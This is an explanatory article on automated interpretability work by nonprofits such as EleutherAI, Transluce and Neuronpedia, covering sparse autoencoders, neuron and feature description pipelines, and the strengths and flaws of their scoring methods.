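# Nonprofit Automated Interpretability since 2024 and What It Adds to the Frontier Labs' Work

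## What automated interpretability is and which nonprofits do it

Automated interpretability is the use of AI models to describe, test and question the internals and behaviour of other AI models. It grew out of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained neural network do. In May 2023, a team at OpenAI used GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, to write a short description of every neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and published the results. Since 2024, two nonprofits, Transluce and EleutherAI, have done much of the public work outside the frontier labs, which are the companies that train the most capable models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

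### Neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, layer by layer, until the last layer predicts the next token. Unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed, activations change with each text, so they are the natural thing to study to learn what the model computes on a particular input. Outsiders can read activations only in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

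A neuron is one hidden unit in a model's feed-forward (MLP) layers, and it has one activation value per token. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all. Some seem easy to interpret. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces an example in which GPT-4 described a neuron in GPT-2's fifth layer as activating on citations. The neuron's real activations on the phrase "(Testament of Moses 1:16–17)" match that description.

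Most neurons are messier, and some activate on five or six different things with no visible pattern. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists the problem among the acknowledged limits of OpenAI's 2023 work. The leading hypothesis is that a model stores a concept as a weighted mixture of many neurons, so any one neuron takes part in many concepts. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) starts from this hypothesis.

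A toy model with two neurons and three concepts shows how this can work. Suppose the model represents cats as (1, 0), with the first neuron on and the second off, contracts as (0, 1), and rain as (0.7, 0.7). Later layers can tell the three concepts apart if they rarely occur on the same token. But a person who looks only at the first neuron will see it activate on both cats and rain, and won't find an idea that connects them.

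A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on a model's activations to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns an activation into a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each coefficient by a fixed pattern from a large learned dictionary and adds up the results, which should come out close to the original activation. Each pattern in the dictionary is a feature (some papers say "latent"). Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, write a common form of the training objective as

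$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - b - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\right]$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ the list of coefficients, $D$ the dictionary and $b$ a constant offset. The first term grows when the reconstruction is inaccurate. The second grows when the coefficients are many or large, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the researchers will trade for a shorter list. In the toy model, the activation (0.7, 0.7) could be 0.7 of cats plus 0.7 of contracts, or it could be one unit of rain. Both sums rebuild it exactly. The penalty favours the sum with one item in it, and that pushes training towards a dictionary with an entry for rain.

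Real dictionaries may not recover the concepts that a model actually uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies, point out that the training objective rewards only reconstruction and sparsity. A single concept can split across several features, and a specialised feature can absorb part of a broader one. For example, a feature for Paris may activate on the word "Paris" while a general feature for cities stays at zero. An inactive feature is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the information. Still, features have tended to be easier to describe than neurons, which is why so much of the field moved to them.

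That move made the labelling problem much worse. Paulo and colleagues worked with dictionaries of up to 131,000 features for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. Dictionaries of that size for every layer of a forty-layer model would contain over five million features. At ten minutes per feature, one person would need more than eighty working years to label the first million.

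Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of models, once ran a game in which people wrote descriptions of neurons. Neuronpedia later reported that the game collected a little over 10,000 descriptions and that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. But 10,000 descriptions would cover only about 3% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards.

### GPT-4 describes GPT-2

OpenAI gave the same problem of scale as its reason for automating. Its 2023 announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, argues that manual inspection does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, and that a method built on AI would improve as AI improved. In the paper of the same title, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) credit Nick Cammarata with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons and William Saunders with the first method for scoring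 the results.

The model under study, here GPT-2 XL, is called the subject model. GPT-4 served as both the explainer, which writes the descriptions, and the simulator, which tests them. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes how the researchers ran the subject model over 50,000 pieces of text and, for each neuron, kept the 20 on which it activated most strongly. The explainer read such passages with the activation value beside each token and wrote a short phrase about what the neuron responds to. The simulator then received the phrase and some text, without the true values, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token from 0 to 10.

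The simulation score is the correlation between the true activations and the predicted ones. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the formula from OpenAI's released code, which pools the tokens of all the test passages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the true activation on token $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the prediction, and the bars mark averages. Suppose that the description is "days of the week" and the test text has four tokens:

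| Token | We | met | Tuesday | night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

The true values average 2.25 and the predictions 2. The products of the paired deviations from those averages sum to 38. The squared deviations sum to 44.75 for the true values and 34 for the predictions, so the score is 38 divided by the square root of 44.75 × 34, or about 0.97. If the simulator had predicted 7 for "met" and 1 for "Tuesday", the score would have dropped to about −0.26. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, which is useful because a phrase like "days of the week" indicates where a neuron should activate but not the units.

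The paper also used a more demanding test, called ablation scoring. The researchers replaced the neuron's real activations inside the subject model with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. They compared that change with the change from holding the neuron at its average value. A perfect description scores 1, and a description no better than the average scores 0. Ablation scoring took a lot of compute, so the paper relied mostly on correlation, which the team found to be a reasonable substitute.

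The scores were low, averaging 0.15 according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the OpenAI data. OpenAI reported just over 1,000 neurons with a score of 0.8 or more, about a third of one percent of the total, and conceded that most of these were not very interesting. GPT-4's explanations scored lower than those written by humans, which did not score well either. Scores fell in later layers and fell steeply with larger subject models, which was discouraging for anyone who hoped to apply the method to GPT-4 itself.

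In one experiment in the paper, the team searched for mixtures of neurons that GPT-4 could describe well, alternating between writing a description and adjusting the mixture to raise the description's score. Atkinson and Feucht report that in the tenth layer the mixtures scored 0.718 on average and the neurons 0.147. Because the search optimised the score directly, some of the gain may not reflect a real improvement. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of the trouble came from describing individual neurons, and sparse autoencoders soon offered a more systematic way to find better mixtures.

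These figures describe how well the GPT-4 of 2023 explained a model from 2019, so we can infer little from them about what a current explainer can do. However, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still uses the same scoring procedure, simulation, as one of four scoring methods, with Google's Gemini Flash as the simulator.

The procedure has known flaws, and one of the first audits found them even among the highest-scoring descriptions. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the neurons with scores of at least 0.8. They wrote new sentences around words that each description covered, and also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron. Precision, the share of covered words on which the neuron activated, was 0.64. Recall, the share of the neuron's activations that the description covered, was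 0.50. One neuron described as "days of the week" activated on Wednesday in one test sentence but not on Thursday in another.

Huang and colleagues trace the high error rate among descriptions scoring above 0.8 to the ten passages used to compute each score, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five drawn at random. For example, a neuron that activates only on "2000" might be described as activating on "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake would lower the score only if "2001" appeared in one of the five random passages, which almost never happens when they are drawn from a large corpus. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect how the model uses the concepts in their descriptions. They had GPT-2 XL complete prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the neuron's value with its value from a different prompt, and checked whether the answer changed to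 match the other prompt. They found little or no evidence that it did.

A second weakness, found only recently, is that a simulator can score fairly well by distinguishing passages where a neuron is more active from those where it is less active, without identifying the words that activate it. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest passages first, and Chen tested a rule that ignores both the description and the text and predicts activity throughout those five. On a sample of 400 neurons, the rule scored 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4. Chen devised the rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages, so the result is not evidence that GPT-4 exploited the order. But it does make a simulation score hard to interpret without a baseline of this kind.

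Cost was the more immediate obstacle, since simulation requires a prediction for every token. EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features with earlier methods would cost about $200,000, and cheaper scoring methods became one of its main contributions. In 2024, Anthropic used a procedure much like OpenAI's on features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. The labs had published both the basic method and a large-scale application of it before Transluce existed.

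In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had spent the past year moving away from its long-term project of decomposing whole models into interpretable parts. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Much of the nonprofits' work in 2026 is in the same areas.

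### Transluce and EleutherAI

Transluce launched on 23 October 2024. Its co-founder and chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, is an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a former research scientist at OpenAI, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile on a Singapore government website. The other founder, Sarah Schwettmann, is its chief scientist. She has a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences and a background as a research scientist at MIT, according to MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann, Jacob Steinhardt*, a page from a research mentoring programme.

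Schwettmann had already helped to take automated interpretability beyond OpenAI's single pass of describing and scoring. At MIT, she and Tamar Rott Shaham led the work on MAIA, an agent that studies the components of image models. Atkinson and Feucht explain that MAIA gives GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, a question about a neuron. GPT-4V then generates or edits pictures to test a guess, checks the resulting activations and plans its next experiment. MAIA could therefore look for counterexamples, while the explainer in OpenAI's pipeline could only summarise the passages that researchers gave it.

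In their launch letter, Transluce's founders described their aim as "open, scalable technology for understanding AI systems and steering them in the public interest". They made the familiar argument that scalable methods are needed because current ones take too much human labour. They also argued for a separate organization, because companies with commercial priorities have a conflict of interest and cannot be the main judges of whether their own models are safe. They planned to release their tools as open source, try them in public on open-weight models, and then work with labs and governments to bring internal assessments up to the same standard. The labour shortage doesn't by itself justify a nonprofit, since labs face it too and have more computing power. The conflict of interest is a reason to use an outside evaluator, but only to the extent that the evaluator is independent and has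 access to the models that matter.

Transluce is a US tax-exempt charity, a 501(c)(3), registered as Clarity AI Research Inc. Its stated purpose has shifted over two years. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, puts independent and trustworthy evaluations of AI systems before tools for oversight. It also sets conditions on money from AI developers and their employees. Transluce's output has shifted in the same direction. The three technical reports it published on launch day covered neuron descriptions, agents that search for inputs that elicit a chosen behaviour, and an interface for inspecting a model's neurons. Of the 29 entries on Transluce's *Research* page in November 2026, 11 concern training models for oversight, a category that now includes the neuron work, 10 are evaluations, and 5 are investigations of incidents involving AI agents.

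Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. Gao later worked at OpenAI, where he came up with the 2023 paper's search for describable mixtures of neurons. For its first few years, EleutherAI was known for training and releasing language models. It later explained that it did this partly because its researchers needed hands-on access to large models, and hardly any were public at the time. Interpretability was one of the subjects they wanted to study with these models.

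EleutherAI incorporated as a nonprofit research institute in early 2023, led by Stella Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit and funded by donations and grants, The NonProfit Times reported. Until then, contributors had mostly done the research on top of full-time jobs. EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators, who still do most of their work on the public Discord server. Its mission includes researching the interpretability and alignment of open models and ensuring that more than a handful of companies can study such models. It works on automated interpretability alongside training data, evaluation software and safeguards for open-weight models. It counts among the post-2024 groups because of one project, the feature-description pipeline it released in 2024.

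No other nonprofit founded since 2024 appears to have automated interpretability as its main work. The closest is Decode Research, which builds and runs Neuronpedia. According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), the site has a fiscal sponsor, Ashgro Inc. A fiscal sponsor is an existing organization that handles a project's money and legal duties. Neuronpedia dropped its game in early 2024 to become a platform for researchers, and it works with automatic descriptions on a very large scale. In a funding request, Decode Research planned 40 million pages for features of Google's Gemma models, each with a description from a language model. In November 2026, the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. But Neuronpedia mainly provides hosting and tools, often for methods that Anthropic, Google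 DeepMind or EleutherAI devised, and the site predates 2024.

Goodfire also studies the internals of AI models, but it is a venture-backed, for-profit startup, so it serves here as a comparison to the nonprofits. Its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors. OpenAI has since considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*.

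## EleutherAI's open pipeline for describing features

EleutherAI released the first version of its pipeline on 30 July 2024, about three months before Transluce launched. The code, then named sae-auto-interp and now Delphi, has an Apache licence, so anyone can use and modify it. Paulo and colleagues presented the fuller version at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2025. EleutherAI wanted scoring to be cheap enough for millions of features and the whole process to run on models that anyone can download.

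### From activations to a description

The pipeline first runs the subject model and its sparse autoencoder over a large sample of text and stores every non-zero feature activation with its token and position. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, split into passages of 256 tokens. In the 131,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of the features in a layer activated fewer than 200 times on this text, and 15% never activated. When the team switched to text closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% never activated, so the choice of text affects which features can be described.

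The pipeline then selects 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature. OpenAI had given its explainer only the passages with the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues compared this method with two others. One samples at random from all the activating passages. The other sorts the passages by activation strength, divides them into ten equal groups and takes four from each.

The choice of passages can change the description a great deal. One feature's description, when based on its strongest passages, was about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A description based on a wider sample also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. In detection, one of the tests described below, the wider description was right for 93% of passages and the narrow one for 74%. But a wider sample can also obscure the pattern. Another feature's strongest passages were about food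 and leftovers, and the description based on them scored 89%. A random sample led to a vague description about prepositions and possession, which scored 54%, barely better than guessing. On average the wider samples did slightly better, and the team recommended them.

The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, receives each passage as ordinary text with the active tokens in double angle brackets and their strengths listed afterwards. In "he was over the moon to find", for example, the brackets go around "over the moon". Its task is to write one short description of what the marked tokens have in common. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering made the process much slower and didn't noticeably improve the descriptions. Showing it more than 40 passages didn't help either. Because each passage is only 32 tokens long, Paulo and colleagues expected the pipeline to do badly on features that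 depend on longer stretches of text.

### Scoring by input

A description of a feature can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gave the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" covers every activation but also many texts where the feature doesn't activate. The description "stop after don't" is accurate but misses the activations after "won't". The broad description can still score well on simulation, OpenAI's test, because a simulator that marks every "stop" will correlate well with the true activations. EleutherAI instead treated the description as a classifier that should separate texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.

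**Detection** is the simplest version. The scorer reads the description and a few passages, and answers yes or no for each one. Suppose that it reads ten texts, five of which activate the feature. It recognises four of the five but misses one, and it wrongly says yes to one of the five others. Balanced accuracy is the average of its success rates on the two groups:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{4}{5}+\frac{4}{5}\right) = 0.8$$

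Balanced accuracy averages a scorer's accuracy on activating and non-activating texts, which matters when the two groups differ in size. EleutherAI's first tests used 50 activating and 20 non-activating texts per feature, so a scorer that labeled every text as activating would have been right 71% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would have been 0.5, the same as guessing.

A description that scores 0.8 can still be a poor guide to finding the feature in ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues note that a typical feature activates in less than 0.01% of contexts, which is at most 100 in a million. A scorer with the error rates above would find 80 of those 100 and raise about 200,000 false alarms. Detection also doesn't measure whether the description identifies the right token, and random non-activating texts are usually so different from the activating ones that a scorer can tell them apart even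 with a sloppy description.

**Fuzzing** tests whether a description picks out the right tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the description. The pipeline marks the tokens that activate the feature in some passages and the wrong tokens in others. Fuzzing can miss errors about context. One Gemma feature activates on "is" in certain sentences, and its description mentions verbs that link a subject to more information. The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because "is" fits it, but 0.43 on detection, because nearly any sentence contains such a verb. Fuzzing can also be too easy. A description about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the simulator had to predict which parts of the address would activate the feature.

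**Surprisal** scoring asks whether the description makes the text easier to predict. A base language model, one trained only to continue text, computes the probability of passage $x$ after reading the description $z$, and again after reading a stock phrase $z_0$, "Various unrelated sentences":

$$V(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

A passage about a bank should gain more from the description "text related to banking" than a passage about football, and $V$ measures that gain. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage has a higher $V$ than a randomly chosen non-activating one. Its weakness is that $V$ covers the whole passage, so a description of a single common word may hardly change it. Paulo and colleagues thought their version needed more work.

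**Embedding** scoring treats the description as a search query. A small model turns the description and each passage into lists of numbers, and the score measures how reliably the activating passages lie closer to the description than the non-activating ones do. This method needs very little compute, but it works better for topics than for grammar. A feature for "plus" and similar connectives scored 0.73 on simulation and only 0.43 on embedding, since sentences containing "plus" can be about any topic.

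Paulo and colleagues compared the scores on 800 descriptions. They also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular passages. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two measures rank the descriptions in the same order.

| Score | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 | $676 |
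| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 | $588 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 | not given |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 | about $50 |
| Simulation | 1 | 0.60 | $3,600 |

Fuzzing agreed with people at least as well as simulation did, at about a fifth of the cost. That comparison uses a cheaper variant of simulation that needs access to a model's internal probabilities, which the providers of the best closed models didn't offer. Without that access, simulation cost $18,700. Paulo and colleagues recommend using fuzzing and detection together, because a description that gets the tokens right but the context wrong will do well on only one of them.

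EleutherAI's best-known estimate of these savings, from July 2024, was that describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, versus about $200,000 with earlier methods. Those prices and models are now out of date, but the reason for the gap is more lasting. Scoring five examples by simulation took about 24,000 prompt tokens, compared with fewer than 800 for detection or fuzzing.

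### Scoring by output

Some features have no simple pattern in the text that activates them. EleutherAI found one in Pythia, its own family of small models, that activated on a jumble of function words and punctuation marks. The feature made "her", "she", "herself" and "hers" more likely as the next token, so its effect on the output is easy to describe: it helps the model produce female pronouns. Predicting where it activates is harder, because a scorer would have to work out where the model is about to write such a pronoun, which means reproducing much of the model's computation.

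**Intervention** scoring tests descriptions of this kind. The pipeline cuts a passage at the first token where the feature activates, raises the feature's activation artificially, and lets the subject model write up to eight more tokens. It also lets the model continue the same passage without the change. A scorer then measures how much more likely the description becomes after the altered text:

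$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

Suppose the scorer gives "she/her pronouns" a probability of 2% after the normal text and 16% after the altered text. The difference in natural logarithms is about 2.1, and the score is the average of this difference over many passages. Paulo and colleagues compare only interventions of equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's next-token probabilities. Otherwise, a researcher could raise any feature's score by pushing it so hard that the model repeats one word, which is easy to describe.

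In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One of them, with a detection score of only 0.6, makes the model write words about reputation. Intervention scores were also much higher for real features than for random ones, and for correct descriptions than for shuffled ones. These results answer part of the objection Huang and colleagues raised about OpenAI's neurons, whose descriptions contained little about how the neurons affected the output. But intervention scoring is also limited in early layers, where nearly every feature scored low. This is probably because early features affect the output only through many later steps, and eight tokens leave little room for a slow effect to appear.

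### Results on Gemma and Llama

Paulo and colleagues ran the pipeline on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using autoencoders that differed in size, activation function and training loss. Some autoencoders read the output of an MLP layer and others read the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. The median feature in the larger Gemma dictionary scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.73 and 0.70 for a dictionary of 16,000 features for the same model. The best results, 0.81 and 0.83, came from a dictionary of 262,000 features for Llama's residual stream. Even when the team counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token, Llama's neurons scored just 0.55 and 0.53, little better than random descriptions at 0.51.

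The choice of explainer mattered less than one might expect:

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

In EleutherAI's 2024 post, open models did somewhat worse than Claude, but here the difference is negligible. The team had tuned its prompts for Llama, so Claude may have done better with prompts tuned for it. Still, the result meant that a group that couldn't afford commercial models could describe features about as well as one that could.

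### How far to trust the scores

A feature can score well without reflecting anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the parameters of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the result. In the larger models, features from the random versions got fuzzing scores close to those from the trained ones. The random models' features mostly activated on one or a few tokens, so they were easy to describe even though the models computed nothing useful. Paulo and colleagues' random baseline, which scored only 0.55, can't rule out this problem because it used a random autoencoder on a trained model. A better baseline is an autoencoder trained on a random model.

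The scores are also unstable for individual features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, with 1 meaning all of it. When the researchers reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning, the share for detection was 0.82 on one model and 0.93 on another, while fuzzing reached only 0.24 and 0.27. When they drew a new random sample of texts, detection fell to 0.18 and 0.07, and the ten features with the highest detection scores were almost entirely different from one sample to the next. Averages over hundreds of features were much more stable. The scores are therefore reasonable for comparing two dictionaries under identical conditions, but poor for deciding which individual features to trust.

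In October 2026, Chen found a further problem with fuzzing. Delphi's current code always marks the same position in non-activating passages and rarely marks it in activating ones. A rule that checks only this position, without using the description, reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.978. Stored results on Neuronpedia, which runs a modified copy of Delphi's predecessor, have a similar flaw. On those results, a rule that checks whether the middle token is marked scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the code, but a rule that only counts them did nearly as well.

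The language models probably did not use the middle-token rule, because they usually answered correctly in the few cases where that rule gave the wrong answer. They may have used the number of marks, though. Chen also found that Delphi had shown the explainer 10 of the 50 activating passages later used to test each description, a more ordinary mistake that is easy to fix.

### Would a better describer help?

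Delphi's explainer sees the evidence only once before describing a feature. A natural improvement is an agent that can run experiments, as MAIA did for image models. Parkhamchuk and Payne built one in the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI alignment research. They first read Delphi's descriptions of 50 features from Gemma 2 2B and judged 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about the output, two were wrong, and three were unclear or too long, including one that used 89 words where the researchers needed 14.

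Their agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could write sentences to test a guess, look at weaker activations, change a feature's value to see the effect, and score its own drafts. They compared it with Delphi on 27 features. They also asked human interpretability researchers to describe the same features using Neuronpedia's tools.

| Describer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
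| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne's headline comparison is 82% for the agent, 84% for Delphi and 58% for the experts. This overstates the gap, because the experts' figure is their detection score alone, while the other two are averages of three scores. The experts' average was 68%, which is still clearly worse. The agent gained nothing from its experiments, which cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, or at least $390,000 for a million features. Paulo and colleagues had put the cost of one-shot descriptions at $200 per million features.

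Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that no short description can predict some features well, because the feature mixes several concepts or another feature has absorbed part of its concept. They call their results weak evidence for this, but I think the experts' scores are no evidence for it. The experts wrote for accuracy and included qualifications that the scorer didn't process well. For one feature, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. If the expert's description is more accurate, as Parkhamchuk and Payne believe, its lower score comes from a flaw in the scorer.

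Another of their results supports the same conclusion. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent. Scores above 84% were therefore possible, though the script may have reached them by choosing descriptions that suited the scorer rather than more accurate ones. Sorting the features by how far their activations concentrate on one token gives better evidence for the ceiling. The best average score any describer reached was about 92% for the most concentrated features and 77% for the most diffuse. But each group has only five features, and diffuse features are harder for a scorer as well as a describer.

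Later agents have done better. *SAGE* (2025) divides the work among several copies of GPT-5 and starts from four candidate descriptions. *From Input to Output* (2026) introduced another agent, DAFI, which scored 91.4% at describing inputs in a test on 100 features, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. On outputs, DAFI scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for an earlier method that looks at which tokens a feature promotes. These scores can't be compared directly with Delphi's 84%, which comes from a different test. However, the 13-point gap between DAFI and SAGE would be hard to explain if the features alone limited how well they could be described.

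EleutherAI has stronger evidence that features matter too, because it changed them while keeping the describer fixed. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) compared sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct an activation, with transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. A transcoder's features must therefore represent steps in the computation. The researchers also added a direct linear path from input to output, which improved accuracy without making the features harder to describe. With the same explainer and scorer, detection scores on a small Pythia model rose from 70.2% to 80.9%. They rose less on the larger Gemma 2 2B, from 75.8% to 79.6%, but the researchers found a benefit on every model they tried.

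A low score can come from the feature or from the model describing it, and current scores can't cleanly separate the two. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried to remove the describer from the measurement. Their intruder test shows a person or a language model five passages, four of which activate the feature, and asks which is the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The researchers, acting as the human judges, averaged 65% on 56 features from a small language model, and only about one feature in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features much as they did, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but a faster version of the test that used a small embedding model agreed much less well with people. Intruder detection can show that a feature has a recognisable pattern even if nobody can describe it, but it doesn't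 produce descriptions, so it complements Delphi rather than replacing it.

### The library and its users

Delphi now supports transcoders as well as sparse autoencoders, and can run with local models or through a commercial service. Its documentation also lists an option that addresses the weak non-activating examples in the original tests. This option searches for passages that are similar in meaning to the activating ones but leave the feature inactive, and a "contrastive" explainer then receives both kinds. For the "stop" feature, the explainer might receive "the bus stop" as a non-activating example, which would be evidence against the description "the word stop".

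Much of the pipeline's use has been in research on autoencoders and on the scores themselves. Heap and colleagues built their experiments on it, and Parkhamchuk and Payne chose it as their baseline because they regarded it as the standard tool. Detection and fuzzing are used more widely than the code. Several groups found faults in the method quickly, in large part because EleutherAI had published it in working form, so anyone could rerun it on a random model or read how it places its marks. Open Philanthropy funded the original work, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied the computing power.

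### Neuronpedia

EleutherAI worked with Neuronpedia, the main site for looking up features of open-weight models, to publish its feature descriptions for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each feature has a page with the passages that activate it most strongly, the next tokens it promotes, and a box where visitors can test their own text. Visitors can search descriptions by meaning, or enter a sentence and see which features respond. They can also change a feature's activation and see how the model's answers change. Programs can do all of this through an API that has been open since March 2024.

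Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 with data and code from OpenAI's neuron project. He still leads it at Decode Research. Anthropic identified Curt Tigges as Decode's science lead when it released its circuit-tracing tools through the site. In March 2025, the team published the site's code and data. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) counted more than 50 million descriptions and 3 billion activations from 11 models. Outsiders can download all the data or run a private copy of the site with their own models.

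The descriptions vary in quality, and many come from cheap models. *SAEExplainer* (2026), a paper on training models to write descriptions, identifies the site's default explainer as GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, although some features have newer descriptions from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before relying on a description, a researcher should check which model wrote it and test the feature on a few sentences.

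Neuronpedia is also less separate from the labs than its nonprofit status might suggest. It hosts the labs' work and lists Anthropic among its supporters, along with Open Philanthropy and the Long Term Future Fund. These ties are mostly an advantage for a public library, since the labs' dictionaries would be much harder to use without Neuronpedia.

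## Transluce's trained models for describing neurons

EleutherAI reduced the compute needed to score descriptions by replacing simulation with easier tests. Transluce kept simulation but trained a small model to do it with less compute. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta with 14,336 of these neurons in each of its 32 layers. Transluce now lists the report as *Scaling Automatic Neuron Explanation*.

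Neurons are already part of the model, so the team didn't have to train a sparse autoencoder first, as it would have to get features. Llama's neurons can take negative as well as positive values, and the two directions often have related meanings. One neuron reaches its highest values on mentions of the east, such as "east coast", and its lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest. The team therefore described the two directions of each neuron separately.

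### Writing many descriptions and keeping the best

The team's first explainer was GPT-4o-mini. It received 10 to 20 of the passages that activated a neuron most strongly, with the active tokens marked, and wrote a description. The team sampled 50 descriptions this way, varying the passages and the worked example in the prompt. A simulator then scored each description on new text, made up of 20 strongly activating passages and five random ones. Five candidates for one neuron show why it helps to have a choice:

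| Candidate description, abridged | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Stability, reliability or the quality of something | 0.08 |
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

The passages that activated this neuron most strongly included a notice to shareholders, a Russian sentence about data sets and an Italian one about dark matter. They share no subject, and a single attempt to describe the neuron would probably have missed the pattern.

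Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as a simulator because scoring 50 candidates for each neuron with a large prompted model would have been too slow. They wanted to train it on accurate descriptions, but they needed a simulator to find out which descriptions were accurate, so they trained twice. The first simulator learned from randomly chosen candidates. They used it to rank the candidates for a new set of 2,000 neurons, and then trained the final simulator on the highest-ranked ones.

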